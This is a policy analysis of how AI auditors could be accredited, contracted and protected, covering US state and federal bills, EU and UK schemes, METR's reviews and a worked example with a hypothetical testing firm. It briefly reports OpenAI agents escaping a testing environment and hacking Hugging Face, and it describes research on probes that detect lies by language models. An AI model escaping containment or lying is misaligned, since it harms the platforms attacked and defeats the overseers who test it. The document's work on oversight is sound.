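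An applicant will have to show much more than it would to join the register. Rowan would submit its qualifications, the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use, and documents that let the agency check Rowan's statements. The agency has to consider whether Rowan can assess an AI system's risks, has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The law lets the agency decide how to test all this, so it could use a blind test with a planted weakness or a review of CVs.

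The previous draft defined an IVO as an auditor with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The final criteria still rule out operational and management dependence but omit financial dependence. Under SB 813, the agency instead considers whether the IVO ensures that financial relationships do not affect its judgement. The IVO may accept reasonable market rates from the company, so long as payment does not depend on the results.

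The stricter wording might have left California with hardly any eligible IVOs, since an auditor that earns most of its fees from two developers depends on them financially in any ordinary sense. But the replacement is much harder to enforce. The agency could use an auditor's accounts to work out that a client provides 60% of its fees, but to show that the money changed the auditor's judgement, it would need something like the re-measurements in Gujarat. It could avoid this problem by putting a revenue limit in its own criteria, which the law appears to allow.

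The working groups that advise on the criteria must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work and where a test could go wrong, but they will also help decide who may audit their employers. Requiring engineers from competing companies makes it harder for one company to shape the criteria in its own favour, though all of the companies might still prefer undemanding auditors.

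The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the law voluntary, and no developer has to hire an IVO. To get and keep the status, an auditor must apply and then report each year on its methods, funding and governance. Few auditors will have much reason to apply unless customers or insurers ask for IVOs or later laws require them.

### States that would make audits compulsory

In July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Virginia's HB 797 instead orders a study of licensing before the state commits to any scheme.

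Accreditation matters more once audits are compulsory. A developer that buys an audit voluntarily presumably wants a credible one, perhaps to persuade a sceptical customer, so it has reason to avoid obscure firms. When the law requires the audit, the developer may only want the paperwork, as many of Gujarat's plants seem to have.

New York's S. 10373, which Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would phase in accreditation. Large frontier developers would have to hire a verifier every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. The verifier would also look for public statements that its findings contradict. Until January 1, 2029, a developer could choose any verifier, provided neither had a financial stake in the other and the verifier's pay did not depend on the result. After that, it could hire only verifiers that the state office had accredited.

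The office would have to write the accreditation rules by July 1, 2028. Applicants would need staff with expertise in both corporate compliance and frontier model safety, so an accounting firm or a group like Rowan would have to hire or contract people from the other field to qualify. The office could also bar a verifier's staff from working for frontier developers for a period after leaving the verifier, the rule that California dropped. It would review its regulations every year to keep up with the market and the science.

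Under S. 10373, the office would have audits to learn from before it accredited anyone. Both the office and the attorney general could ask to see any verifier's unredacted report. An official who read the first two years of reports would have a fair idea of which verifiers did serious work. But developers would be free to choose their verifiers during those years, so they could favour lenient ones, who could then build up the experience that later counts as a qualification.

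If the bill does not pass by the end of the year, when New York's legislative session ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

### The federal licence

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. The auditor would not need a licence. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed IVO to assess throughout the year whether their frameworks and precautions were good enough.

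To get a licence, Larch would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would cover Larch's tests and metrics, how it would keep them up to date and follow up on problems, its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications. Panels of experts in particular risks could advise on whether to grant the licence. The under secretary would have to find that Larch was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed mitigated risk to an acceptable level.

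That is a lot for an official to certify. The bill treats mitigation as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and no test available today can ensure that. A strict official might license nobody. Developers would then have no duty to hire an IVO, because that duty begins only a year after the first IVO with spare capacity gets its licence. A less strict official could read "adequate" as "reasonable by current standards", which is probably what the drafters want.

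Independence from the whole industry is also a stricter requirement than independence from one client, and it would rule out an auditor who owns shares in the client's competitor. But the developer would choose and presumably pay the IVO, and the few companies above the threshold would be almost its only clients. The bill leaves the under secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and funding that reconcile this reliance on developers with the independence requirement.

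The rules on losing a licence are the most original part of the FRONTIER Act. The under secretary would have to revoke it for any of six reasons:

- The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from its plan in a way that seriously impairs its work.
- A material change compromises its independence from the industry.
- Models it verified turn out not to have achieved acceptable risk mitigation.
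- Its methods have become obsolete.
- It has failed to meet its other obligations under the bill.

The fourth reason has an exception. Suppose Larch verifies a model that later turns out to help people make biological weapons. Larch keeps its licence if it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. If Larch hid the weakness to please the developer, it loses its licence and with it all its IVO work. In the model of Larch's choice between reporting and concealing, this increases the penalty for concealing without adding one for reporting. The threat of losing the licence matters more because the bill would make IVOs immune from most lawsuits.

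It would also punish honest mistakes. Larch might miss a danger that nobody knew how to look for and still lose its licence. To protect itself, it could recommend every remedy it could think of, which would soon make it hard for developers to tell which were urgent, or it could decline to assess the riskiest models. If only two IVOs could test for biological risks, an under secretary would face great pressure not to find that one had failed.

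Small groups could take part as subcontractors, as Rowan might. The licensed IVO would remain responsible for their work, but each subcontractor would also have to meet every obligation that applies to the part it performs, including conflict-of-interest rules. This is stricter than Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that people without certificates could do limited technical work, but it would stop an unlicensed shareholder from doing the real work behind a respectable lead auditor.

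The bill's section on IVOs does not stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. Congress's audit office would report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones out and what threatened their independence. Those reports might reveal a pattern of replacements, but they would not protect an IVO that had been replaced.

The bill lapses if it has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Members of both parties have also circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, but nobody has formally introduced it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported in December that the draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. A register of auditors may not count as regulating development, but a state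 law that puts evaluators inside developers' offices might.

### Who else could choose, or nobody at all

California may soon consider taking the choice of evaluator away from developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on December 7, 2026. According to her office's summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the state would assign embedded evaluators to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development.

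If the state assigns evaluators, pleasing the developer doesn't help an evaluator get its next assignment, but the evaluator has a reason to please the state. An official who thinks the developer is important to California's economy might avoid evaluators who cause trouble, and one who wants to look tough might prefer those who always find problems. A published assignment rule, or a random draw among qualified evaluators, would limit officials' ability to do either.

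AB 1 was only newly introduced as of early December, but it already has strong backing. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), a commentary that endorses the bill, notes that the state attorney general is a co-sponsor and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author. It adds that the bill carries out recommendations from a report by the Newsom administration. According to Johnson's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Newsom had asked his experts in September to advise whether to require embedded evaluators and whether to set standards for an adequate audit.

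An industry body could grant the status instead. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that AI companies would pay for. The companies can afford good staff, and a shared fund would at least keep the body from depending on any one of them. But they would share an interest in standards they could all meet. The board that has overseen company auditors in the United States since the Enron scandal also gets most of its money from the companies whose accounts those auditors check. However, the SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, so the companies fund it without controlling it. If a body for AI had the same separation, developer funding would matter much less.

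Anthropic has favoured compulsory evaluation without an official body to approve evaluators. In June 2026 it published a policy framework, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length. The framework would require developers of advanced AI to engage at least one "qualified independent evaluator" within six months of enactment. The evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer, and its reviewers could have no major conflicts of interest. It would publish its own assessment of the developer's risk report, including whether it disagreed with the main claims. Anthropic later circulated a bill in Congress, which Politico published in October, that would not require evaluators to hold a licence either.

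A system like that could start quickly, and no official could keep out an unpopular but capable group. Publishing the review would partly replace accreditation, since other experts could see whether the evaluator understood the subject. But this relies heavily on those experts, who could criticise a bad review but couldn't stop the developer from hiring the same evaluator again. Anthropic would also choose its own evaluators under these rules, so it has an interest in keeping the rules light.

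### Europe and Britain

The European Union has two quite different ways of deciding who is qualified, depending on who wants the evaluation.

The main guidance for evaluations that developers arrange themselves is the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the riskiest models agree to use "adequately qualified" independent outside evaluators in most cases. Such an evaluator needs significant expertise in the relevant risk, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees. Under the code, evaluators are not independent if they depend on the developer financially, operationally or managerially. California considered very similar wording and then changed it.

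The developer, rather than an accreditor, decides whether an evaluator meets this description. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can question that decision afterwards. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if it can show that its model is similar to one already known to be safe enough. It is also excused if it looked for a qualified evaluator in good time, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

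Because of the second exception, stricter accreditation could lead to fewer evaluations. If the EU raised the requirements and only two groups in Europe could meet them, developers could more often truthfully say that they had found no qualified evaluator. The Commission would do well to tighten the exception at the same time as the definition, perhaps by keeping its own list of groups with capacity.

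The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts when it evaluates a model itself, including members of a scientific panel that advises the AI Office. They must have the right expertise, be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively, and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. A specialist who does paid work for one developer could therefore have trouble qualifying to test a competitor's model. The developer under evaluation doesn't choose the experts and can face fines for refusing access. This arrangement is closer to the Gujarat reform than anything yet enacted in the United States, but the Commission is likely to use it for occasional investigations, and developers will still arrange most evaluations.

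In September 2025 the UK government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance, its term for outside checking of AI systems. The government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the organisations they work for. It preferred to begin with individuals because the other two routes depend on agreed standards for what a good assessment involves, and it thought those standards were too immature. It planned to bring professional bodies, standards bodies and others together to develop a code of ethics and a description of the skills the job requires.

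This makes sense for an unsettled field. An examiner can check whether someone understands statistics, knows how models fail and can follow evidence through company records, even if experts still disagree about the best biological test. But certifying individuals doesn't control who pays their employer or who can rewrite their conclusions, so the British approach postpones the problem of independence as well as the standards.

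### Whether to accredit auditors before there are standards

Many evaluators want standards soon. Johnson reported that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators. It is harder to decide whether governments should grant official status before those standards exist.

Sceptics fear that an accreditor with no agreed way to judge a biological test would instead assess firms on what it can count, such as degrees, written procedures and years in business. The accredited firms would then have a government's endorsement for whatever they did, much like the credit rating agencies before 2008.

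Criteria written in a hurry are also a risk to small groups, because they are more likely to favour a large accounting firm than a group like Rowan. The firm has the procedures and facilities that Rowan lacks, but it may have no virologist. Once firms have paid to meet a set of criteria, they have a reason to defend them, which could keep outdated tests in use for years.

The first argument for accrediting auditors early is that if anyone can call themselves an auditor, a developer can choose the one least likely to find anything. Illinois now requires audits, so some firms will build their businesses on this work whether or not anyone has vetted them, and they may be harder to exclude later. Standards also tend to develop through practice. An accreditor that has to decide on ten real applications will learn things about good audits that a committee would not.

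Suppose ten firms offer audits, three of them would pass a dangerous model, and a developer with such a model knows which three. To help show what accreditation can do, the table compares the results of letting the developer choose its auditor with those of drawing one at random.

| Situation | Firms left | Lenient firms left | Chance of a false pass if the developer chooses | Chance if somebody draws at random |
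|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accreditation | 10 | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| Accreditation removes two lenient firms | 8 | 1 | 100% | 12.5% |
| It also shuts out four careful small firms | 4 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| It removes all three lenient firms and nobody else | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

If developers choose their own auditors, accreditation can't stop them from picking a lenient one until every lenient firm has been excluded. An accreditor working before standards exist is unlikely to be that accurate. If auditors are assigned at random, even imperfect accreditation helps a good deal, but most of the gain disappears if it also excludes careful small firms. Both sides are therefore partly right, and how much accreditation helps depends on who selects the auditor.

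Real developers don't know exactly which auditors are lenient, and an auditor may be lenient with one client and strict with another. That makes free choice somewhat less harmful than the table suggests. But in the Gujarat trial, certified auditors reported more honestly once plants could not choose them. This is some evidence that who chooses auditors matters more than when to accredit them, although the trial also changed pay and re-checking. No AI scheme has run long enough to provide evidence.

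The harm from a mistaken accreditation decision also depends on the legal effect of the status. If the status only informs the public, wrongly granting it misleads some customers, and the accreditor can withdraw it. If the law forbids unaccredited audits, wrongly refusing it shuts out a competent group altogether. It would be worst if accreditation gave developers a defence in court, because a weak audit would then help them defeat claims by people their models had injured. The first version of SB 813 included such a defence, and California was right to remove it.

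An early scheme could therefore offer narrow and temporary status, with no legal protection for the developer. It might accredit Rowan for biological testing for 18 months, based on a blind test and a review of its contracts. Renewal would depend on the quality of its actual audits. Officials could start checking ownership, funding and contract terms at once, because they can tell whether a developer has the right to veto a report without a settled science of AI testing.

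## Writing an access contract that survives an adverse finding

The contract between Larch, the imaginary testing firm, and the developer it audits settles who can end the work, who controls the report and when Larch gets paid. Few contracts between AI developers and evaluators are public, so most of the stronger terms in the table are drafting suggestions, and the deadlines are illustrative.

| Subject | Weak form | Stronger form |
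|---|---|---|
| Ending the work | Either side may end the contract at any time, for any reason | The contract runs for twelve weeks, and the developer may end it early only for causes on a short list |
| Notice and disputes | The contract ends as soon as Larch receives notice | The developer gives its reasons, and Larch has ten working days to put things right; a neutral decision-maker settles any dispute |
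| Access during a dispute | The developer closes Larch's accounts until the dispute is over | The developer may suspend only the access that causes the concern |
| Payment | Larch receives its fee when the developer accepts the final report | The parties fix the fee in advance, and a third party holds it and pays it out on set dates |
| Publication | Larch needs the developer's written approval | Larch may publish its conclusions and evidence without approval, even if the contract ends early |
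| Company review | The developer may ask for any change, with no deadline | The developer has ten working days to mark confidential or dangerous details, and may not remove a conclusion |
| Scope limitations | The report covers only what Larch tested | The report also lists what Larch asked for and did not get |
| Early ending | Neither side may mention the contract | Both sides publish a short explanation |
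| Other dealings | The contract ignores them | The developer may not punish Larch through other contracts, accounts or free services |

### Ending the work early

Giving both sides the right to end the contract favors the developer, because Larch loses the audit if the developer uses that right, while the developer can hire someone else if Larch does.

The causes for termination can include the dangers that developers cite, such as leaks and misuse of a model, as well as an undisclosed conflict of interest. Only serious breaches should count, since a clause covering "any breach" could let a developer end the contract over a late timesheet. The parties should also state in the contract that adverse findings and disagreements about methods are never causes for termination.

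A developer can also shorten a fixed-term audit by being slow. If Larch receives the model three weeks late, its twelve-week audit becomes a nine-week audit, even though nobody ended it early. The contract should extend the end date by one day for each day the developer is late. This doesn't have to delay the launch, because Larch can finish its work afterwards.

Ten working days is too long to wait if somebody may be stealing a model. In an emergency, the developer could suspend access at once, send written reasons within two working days, and have a decision within five more. If the decision-maker finds the suspension unjustified, Larch gets its access back and the developer pays for the lost days.

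The parties should choose the decision-maker when they sign, because they will struggle to agree on one once they are in dispute. A retired judge with a technical adviser might do. Both would be bound to secrecy, so the developer could give them reasons that it can't make public. But a developer that commissions many audits might use the same judge repeatedly, and the judge would then have a reason to please it, much as an auditor does. Drawing names from a list kept by an outside body would reduce this risk.

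Even if Larch wins the dispute, it could lose more than a week of a twelve-week audit if all its access is cut off. A developer that thinks Larch has mishandled the helpful-only model can withdraw that version, or let Larch use it only on the developer's premises, while Larch goes on testing the public version and reading documents. The developer should also have to keep an exact copy of everything under test. Otherwise Larch might win and get access to a different model.

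### Fixing the fee in advance

If Larch receives its fee only when the developer accepts the report, the developer can withhold the money until it likes what it reads. The developer, in turn, worries that it will pay for poor or unfinished work. To address both problems, the third party could release the fee weekly but hold back the last two weeks' pay until Larch delivers a report with all the agreed parts, such as methods, results and limitations. The third party would check that the parts are there, without judging the conclusions. If Larch breaks the contract, the unspent money goes back to the developer.

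### Who controls the report

Developers have good reasons to read a draft, since Larch might accidentally reveal how a developer trains its models or describe a way past a safeguard that has not yet been repaired. The developer can mark those passages, give a reason for each and suggest other wording. If the developer misses the deadline, Larch may publish. The parties can allow a longer delay for the technical details of an unrepaired flaw, and the decision-maker can settle disputes about particular passages.

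This works only if the contract defines confidential information narrowly. The terms OpenAI published in 2025 included the outputs of unreleased models, which would be most of Larch's evidence. Business groups in California have asked for an even broader duty of confidentiality, in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They wanted auditors to protect trade secrets and also "shareholder interests". Almost any adverse finding could hurt shareholders, so a developer could use that phrase to suppress it. The groups also wanted auditors to face legal consequences for negligence and misconduct, which is reasonable and doesn't require giving developers control of reports.

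In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) recommends a law that would give evaluators much more freedom to publish. Evaluators could not copy, keep or disclose confidential information, such as intellectual property, national security matters, and details of a model's architecture, cost or size. Beyond that, they "should generally not be restricted in what they can publish", including concerns about the developer's risk report or its conduct during the review. The part about conduct would be especially useful to Larch, because even if its test results had to stay secret, it could tell the public that the developer had refused it documents or closed its accounts.

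However, the word "generally" allows exceptions, and the rule does not settle who decides what is confidential. Anthropic proposes a clearer test for developers' own public documents. A developer could redact trade secrets, anything that would materially compromise public safety, model security or national security, and whatever the law requires it to withhold. It could redact only as much as necessary and would have to note the nature of each redaction. Larch's contract could apply the same test to Larch's report.

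Developers have not always offered evaluators in private the terms they endorse in public. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon promised "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. According to a summary of that report, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both still wanted strict control on October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

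Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish. With new firms, it keeps a right to review and approve reports while those firms learn how its models work. A limited review would catch the additional mistakes a new firm may well make about what is confidential. Anthropic's policy gives a well-known group like METR better terms than a newcomer like Larch, which has more to lose from a dispute.

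OpenAI said it doesn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can disclose that it made large cuts. But even a small cut can be important, because removing a single number could hide that a safeguard failed nine times out of ten.

METR has described the terms of several projects, including two about Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), covers part of the company's August 2026 risk report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a longer study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up.

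| METR's project | What developers could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI could block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information | METR changed no conclusions |
| *Frontier Risk Report*, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control | METR published its findings about all four |
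| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing; METR made minor changes after its comments |
| Study of research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative; METR still published its main conclusions |

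The November study shows how hard it can be to separate a secret from a safety finding. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is plausible, since evidence about why one company is speeding up could help its competitors do the same, but readers also need that evidence to judge whether METR's estimate is right.

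METR was allowed to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Under the same terms, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but also reported an unwelcome finding, that it was plausible Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

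The power to redact "any non-public information" is still very broad. A stronger contract would keep METR's right to describe the gaps and let a decision-maker see the removed passages and restore any that fail the agreed test for redaction.

### Specifying access, data and computing power

A developer can leave the contract in force and still give the auditor too little to work with. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

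*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes how three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. They still produced a 91-page report. A contract that guaranteed them only "access" would have done little to improve these terms.

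Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from three resources: access to a model's internals, data (how many answers the auditor can collect) and computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job with different amounts of each resource, and measured computing power by the size of the probe.

In one experiment, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this, so they knew the right answers. Seeing inside a model reduced the error in the estimated gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, while collecting 100 answers instead of 4 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's answers, which an auditor can measure from outside with enough answers.

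Access mattered much more when the developer might be cheating. In another experiment, the developer sometimes passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. A probe given only the model's final predictions did no better than chance, no matter how much data and computing power it had. It did better when it also had access to the raw score behind each prediction and some of the model's internal layers.

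The last experiment tested whether probes could detect lies by four large language models. The researchers scored the probes on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| What the probe received | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one internal layer | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. But the probes were trained on one kind of lie and did much worse on other kinds. Even with the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and extra data sometimes made things worse. An auditor with ample data and access can therefore still miss lies of a kind the probes weren't trained on.

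Larch can't use these numbers to work out how much it needs for a biological audit, because two of the experiments used tiny models and the size of a probe is not the same as the computing budget for retraining a large model. The results do suggest that the parties should negotiate the three resources together, based on the specific question the audit must answer. A developer that won't expose a whole network might offer one internal layer and thousands of conversations, which could be nearly as good for detecting familiar lies. But no quantity of final predictions would be enough to detect swapped responses.

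The contract should name each version of the model that Larch will test, any internals it will see, and the delivery dates. It should state how many answers Larch can collect per day and in total, and which documents and logs it will receive. It should also set a computing budget for retraining and long tests, and specify who pays for it.

A daily limit can matter more than the total. Suppose Larch has 400 questions, wants to ask each one 10 times because the answers vary, and has three versions of the model to test. That makes 12,000 answers. Collecting them takes 12 days at 1,000 a day, but 120 days at 100 a day, which is longer than the twelve-week audit.

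The developer may worry that Larch will run up costs without limit or collect enough answers to copy the model. Fixed ceilings deal with both worries, but they should include a reserve, perhaps a fifth of the total, for following up surprises. If the developer supplies less than it promised, the audit should last longer. The developer should be able to substitute one resource for another only if Larch agrees that it can still answer the same question.

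Exact quantities would also help regulators. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, a government agency could act against a developer if its evaluator lacked the time or access for a high-integrity evaluation. The agency could show inadequate access more easily if the contract promised 12,000 answers and the developer supplied 2,000.

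### Disclosing limits, explaining endings and preventing retaliation

If Larch asked for the helpful-only model and the developer refused, Larch's report should say so and explain which conclusions are weaker as a result. A developer may fear that a list of refused requests will reveal a secret project. Larch could refer to "one internal model" without naming it, and print the developer's reason for refusing beside the entry.

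If the work ends early, each side should have five working days to publish the date, who ended the contract and under which clause, and whether they disagreed about findings, methods or scope. Listed companies in the United States already disclose similar facts when they change auditors. The developer may fear an unfair accusation, but keeping the statement to a few facts and letting each side reply would help with that. If the developer has a reason that it must keep secret for a while, the decision-maker could allow a delay.

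A developer can also punish Larch outside the audit contract. It might cancel another job, close the accounts Larch uses for research or withdraw free model access, which even METR relies on. A ban on retaliation should cover all of these. The developer might reasonably fear being unable to drop a bad supplier, so it should remain free to end other dealings for reasons unrelated to the finding. If it does so within a year of the finding, it should have to prove those reasons, because Larch can't see how the developer made its decision.

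Restrictions on working for competitors can make an auditor easier to pressure. Reuters reported that measures under discussion included stopping evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The companies worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Restricting only the individuals who saw the secrets would address this. If the restriction covered their whole organisation, Larch could have only one such client at a time and would be more afraid of losing that client.

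### A serious finding in week seven

Suppose Larch has a twelve-week contract worth $480,000, or $40,000 a week. On Monday of week seven, it finds that the developer's new model gives real help with making a biological weapon, despite its safeguards. The developer plans to launch the model in week twelve. The table shows what might happen under each kind of contract.

| When | Termination at will | Stronger contract |
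|---|---|---|
| Week 7, Monday | Larch tells the developer about the finding | Larch tells the developer, which saves a copy of the model, its safeguards and the logs |
| Week 7, Wednesday | The developer ends the contract without giving a reason | The developer says Larch used the helpful-only version outside the agreed tests, and suspends access to it; the other work continues |
| Week 7, Friday | Larch has a result it cannot repeat | The developer sends its written reasons |
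| Week 8, Friday | Larch has no access | The decision-maker finds that Larch followed the rules |
| Week 9, Monday | Larch has no access | Larch gets the helpful-only version back and continues its tests |
| Week 12 | The developer launches the model and does not mention Larch's finding | The developer launches the model, and Larch announces that its audit is unfinished |
| Week 14, Wednesday | Larch may not publish | Larch sends the developer its draft, eight working days later than planned |
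| Week 16, Wednesday | Larch may not publish | The developer asks Larch to remove some laboratory details, and also the sentence saying that the safeguards failed; Larch agrees only to the first request |
| Week 17, Wednesday | Larch may not publish | The decision-maker keeps the sentence, and Larch publishes |

If the developer can terminate at will and Larch's fee depended on the developer accepting a final report, Larch receives nothing for more than six weeks' work. The developer may have repaired the safeguards before launch, but Larch can't check the repair and the public never learns that the safeguards needed it. Under the stronger contract, Larch receives its $480,000, plus $64,000 for the eight days it lost to an unjustified suspension.

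If the decision-maker had instead found that Larch did misuse the model, Larch would have lost its access and the unspent part of its fee, and both sides would have explained why. Larch could still have published the week-seven result, clearly marked as unconfirmed. Without that right, a careless mistake by one of Larch's staff could keep a real danger from being made public.

Even under the stronger contract, the full report appears about five weeks after the launch. That is too long to wait if the danger is serious, so the contract should let Larch warn the authorities at any time.

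### What no contract can secure

Larch may not be able to get these terms, because a developer can refuse to sign and hire an auditor who accepts a veto. If an accreditor made the main protections a condition of accreditation, accredited auditors could no longer win work by giving them up. But where the law lets developers use unaccredited auditors, a developer could still hire one who accepts a veto.

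Good terms can also be hard to enforce. A twelve-person firm would struggle to pay for a long lawsuit against a large developer, and a court would probably award money instead of ordering the developer to reopen its systems. So a quick decision and money already held by a third party would help Larch more than a right to sue. No clause can make a dishonest developer reveal a document that Larch doesn't know exists.

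Above all, the contract can't ensure that the developer will invite Larch to audit its next model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute, which had tested earlier ones. This may have had nothing to do with any adverse finding, but it shows how easily a developer can stop cooperating between models, even with a government institute.

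A contract covering the developer's next three major models would ease the pressure on Larch for a while, because Larch would not lose the other two audits if it reported an adverse finding about the first model. The pressure would return as the last audit approached. The contract would also tie the developer for longer to an auditor that might turn out to be poor, so the developer would need a way to replace Larch for bad work, with the neutral decision-maker judging whether the work was bad.

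Anthropic's framework goes further than a contract could by suggesting that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

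## Getting adverse findings to authorities, and protecting those who send them

A contract term can let Larch, the imaginary testing firm, warn the authorities about a dangerous model, but a developer can refuse to agree to it. A law could impose the same term on every developer. The most detailed attempt at such a law in the United States is section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess the largest developers. By September 2026 the bill had not advanced beyond referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

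### Where the report goes

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a developer would have to give its IVO timely access, on request, to unredacted documents, records, staff and systems, and to anything else the IVO reasonably needs. The developer could set only reasonable security rules, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. If Larch were the IVO, it would have to describe in its report any material limit on what it could see or test.

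Larch would send each report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and to the developer at the same time, so the developer could not keep a finding from the government by withholding approval. Larch would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Its lead assessor would have to certify that each report was accurate and left out nothing material.

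The bill's yearly compliance audit covers more developers and gives them more control. The developer has 30 days after receiving the auditor's report to publish a redacted version and send it to officials. It must also give the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. Officials would therefore learn of an adverse finding from the developer, possibly a month after the developer learned of it.

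Even for IVOs, simultaneous delivery applies only to the finished report. The bill does not forbid Larch from showing the developer a draft, so the two could negotiate the wording before any official sees it. Larch and the developer must keep the report and its supporting materials for five years, and the under secretary can ask to see them. Regulations could make clear that supporting materials include drafts.

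### One finding, day by day

Suppose Larch reports that a determined user can get past the developer's filter on biology questions, and recommends a stronger filter. The developer installs one, but later turns it off for some large customers. The table shows the latest day the bill allows for each step. The dates of the complaint and of Larch's discovery are invented.

| Day | What happens | Who is told |
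|---|---|---|
| 0 | Larch reports the weak filter and recommends a stronger one | Under secretary and developer |
| 14 | The developer describes what it has done or plans to do | Larch |
| 21 | Larch gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough | Developer |
| 30 | The developer passes on Larch's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of Larch's report | Under secretary and public |
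| 35 | A state attorney general complains that the redactions are too broad | Under secretary |
| 65 | The under secretary decides whether the redactions were justified | The bill does not specify |
| 75 | Larch learns that the filter is off for some customers, and concludes that a catastrophe may be imminent | Nobody yet |
| 78 | Larch refers the danger to the Secretary of Commerce | Secretary |
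| 82 | Larch sends a supplemental report | Under secretary and developer |
| 89 | The developer replies | Larch |
| 96 | Larch gives a second opinion | Developer |
| 103 | The developer sends its response and Larch's second opinion | Under secretary |

The supplemental report is due within seven days after Larch concludes that an earlier finding of safety no longer holds, a remedy it recommended is no longer adequate, or the developer's account of its own actions has become inaccurate. The 72-hour referral applies only to an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophe as, roughly, one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

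After the referral, the secretary could order the developer to stop offering the model to those customers. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The bill provides these orders for dangers that cannot wait for the exchange of letters, but it doesn't require the secretary to issue them.

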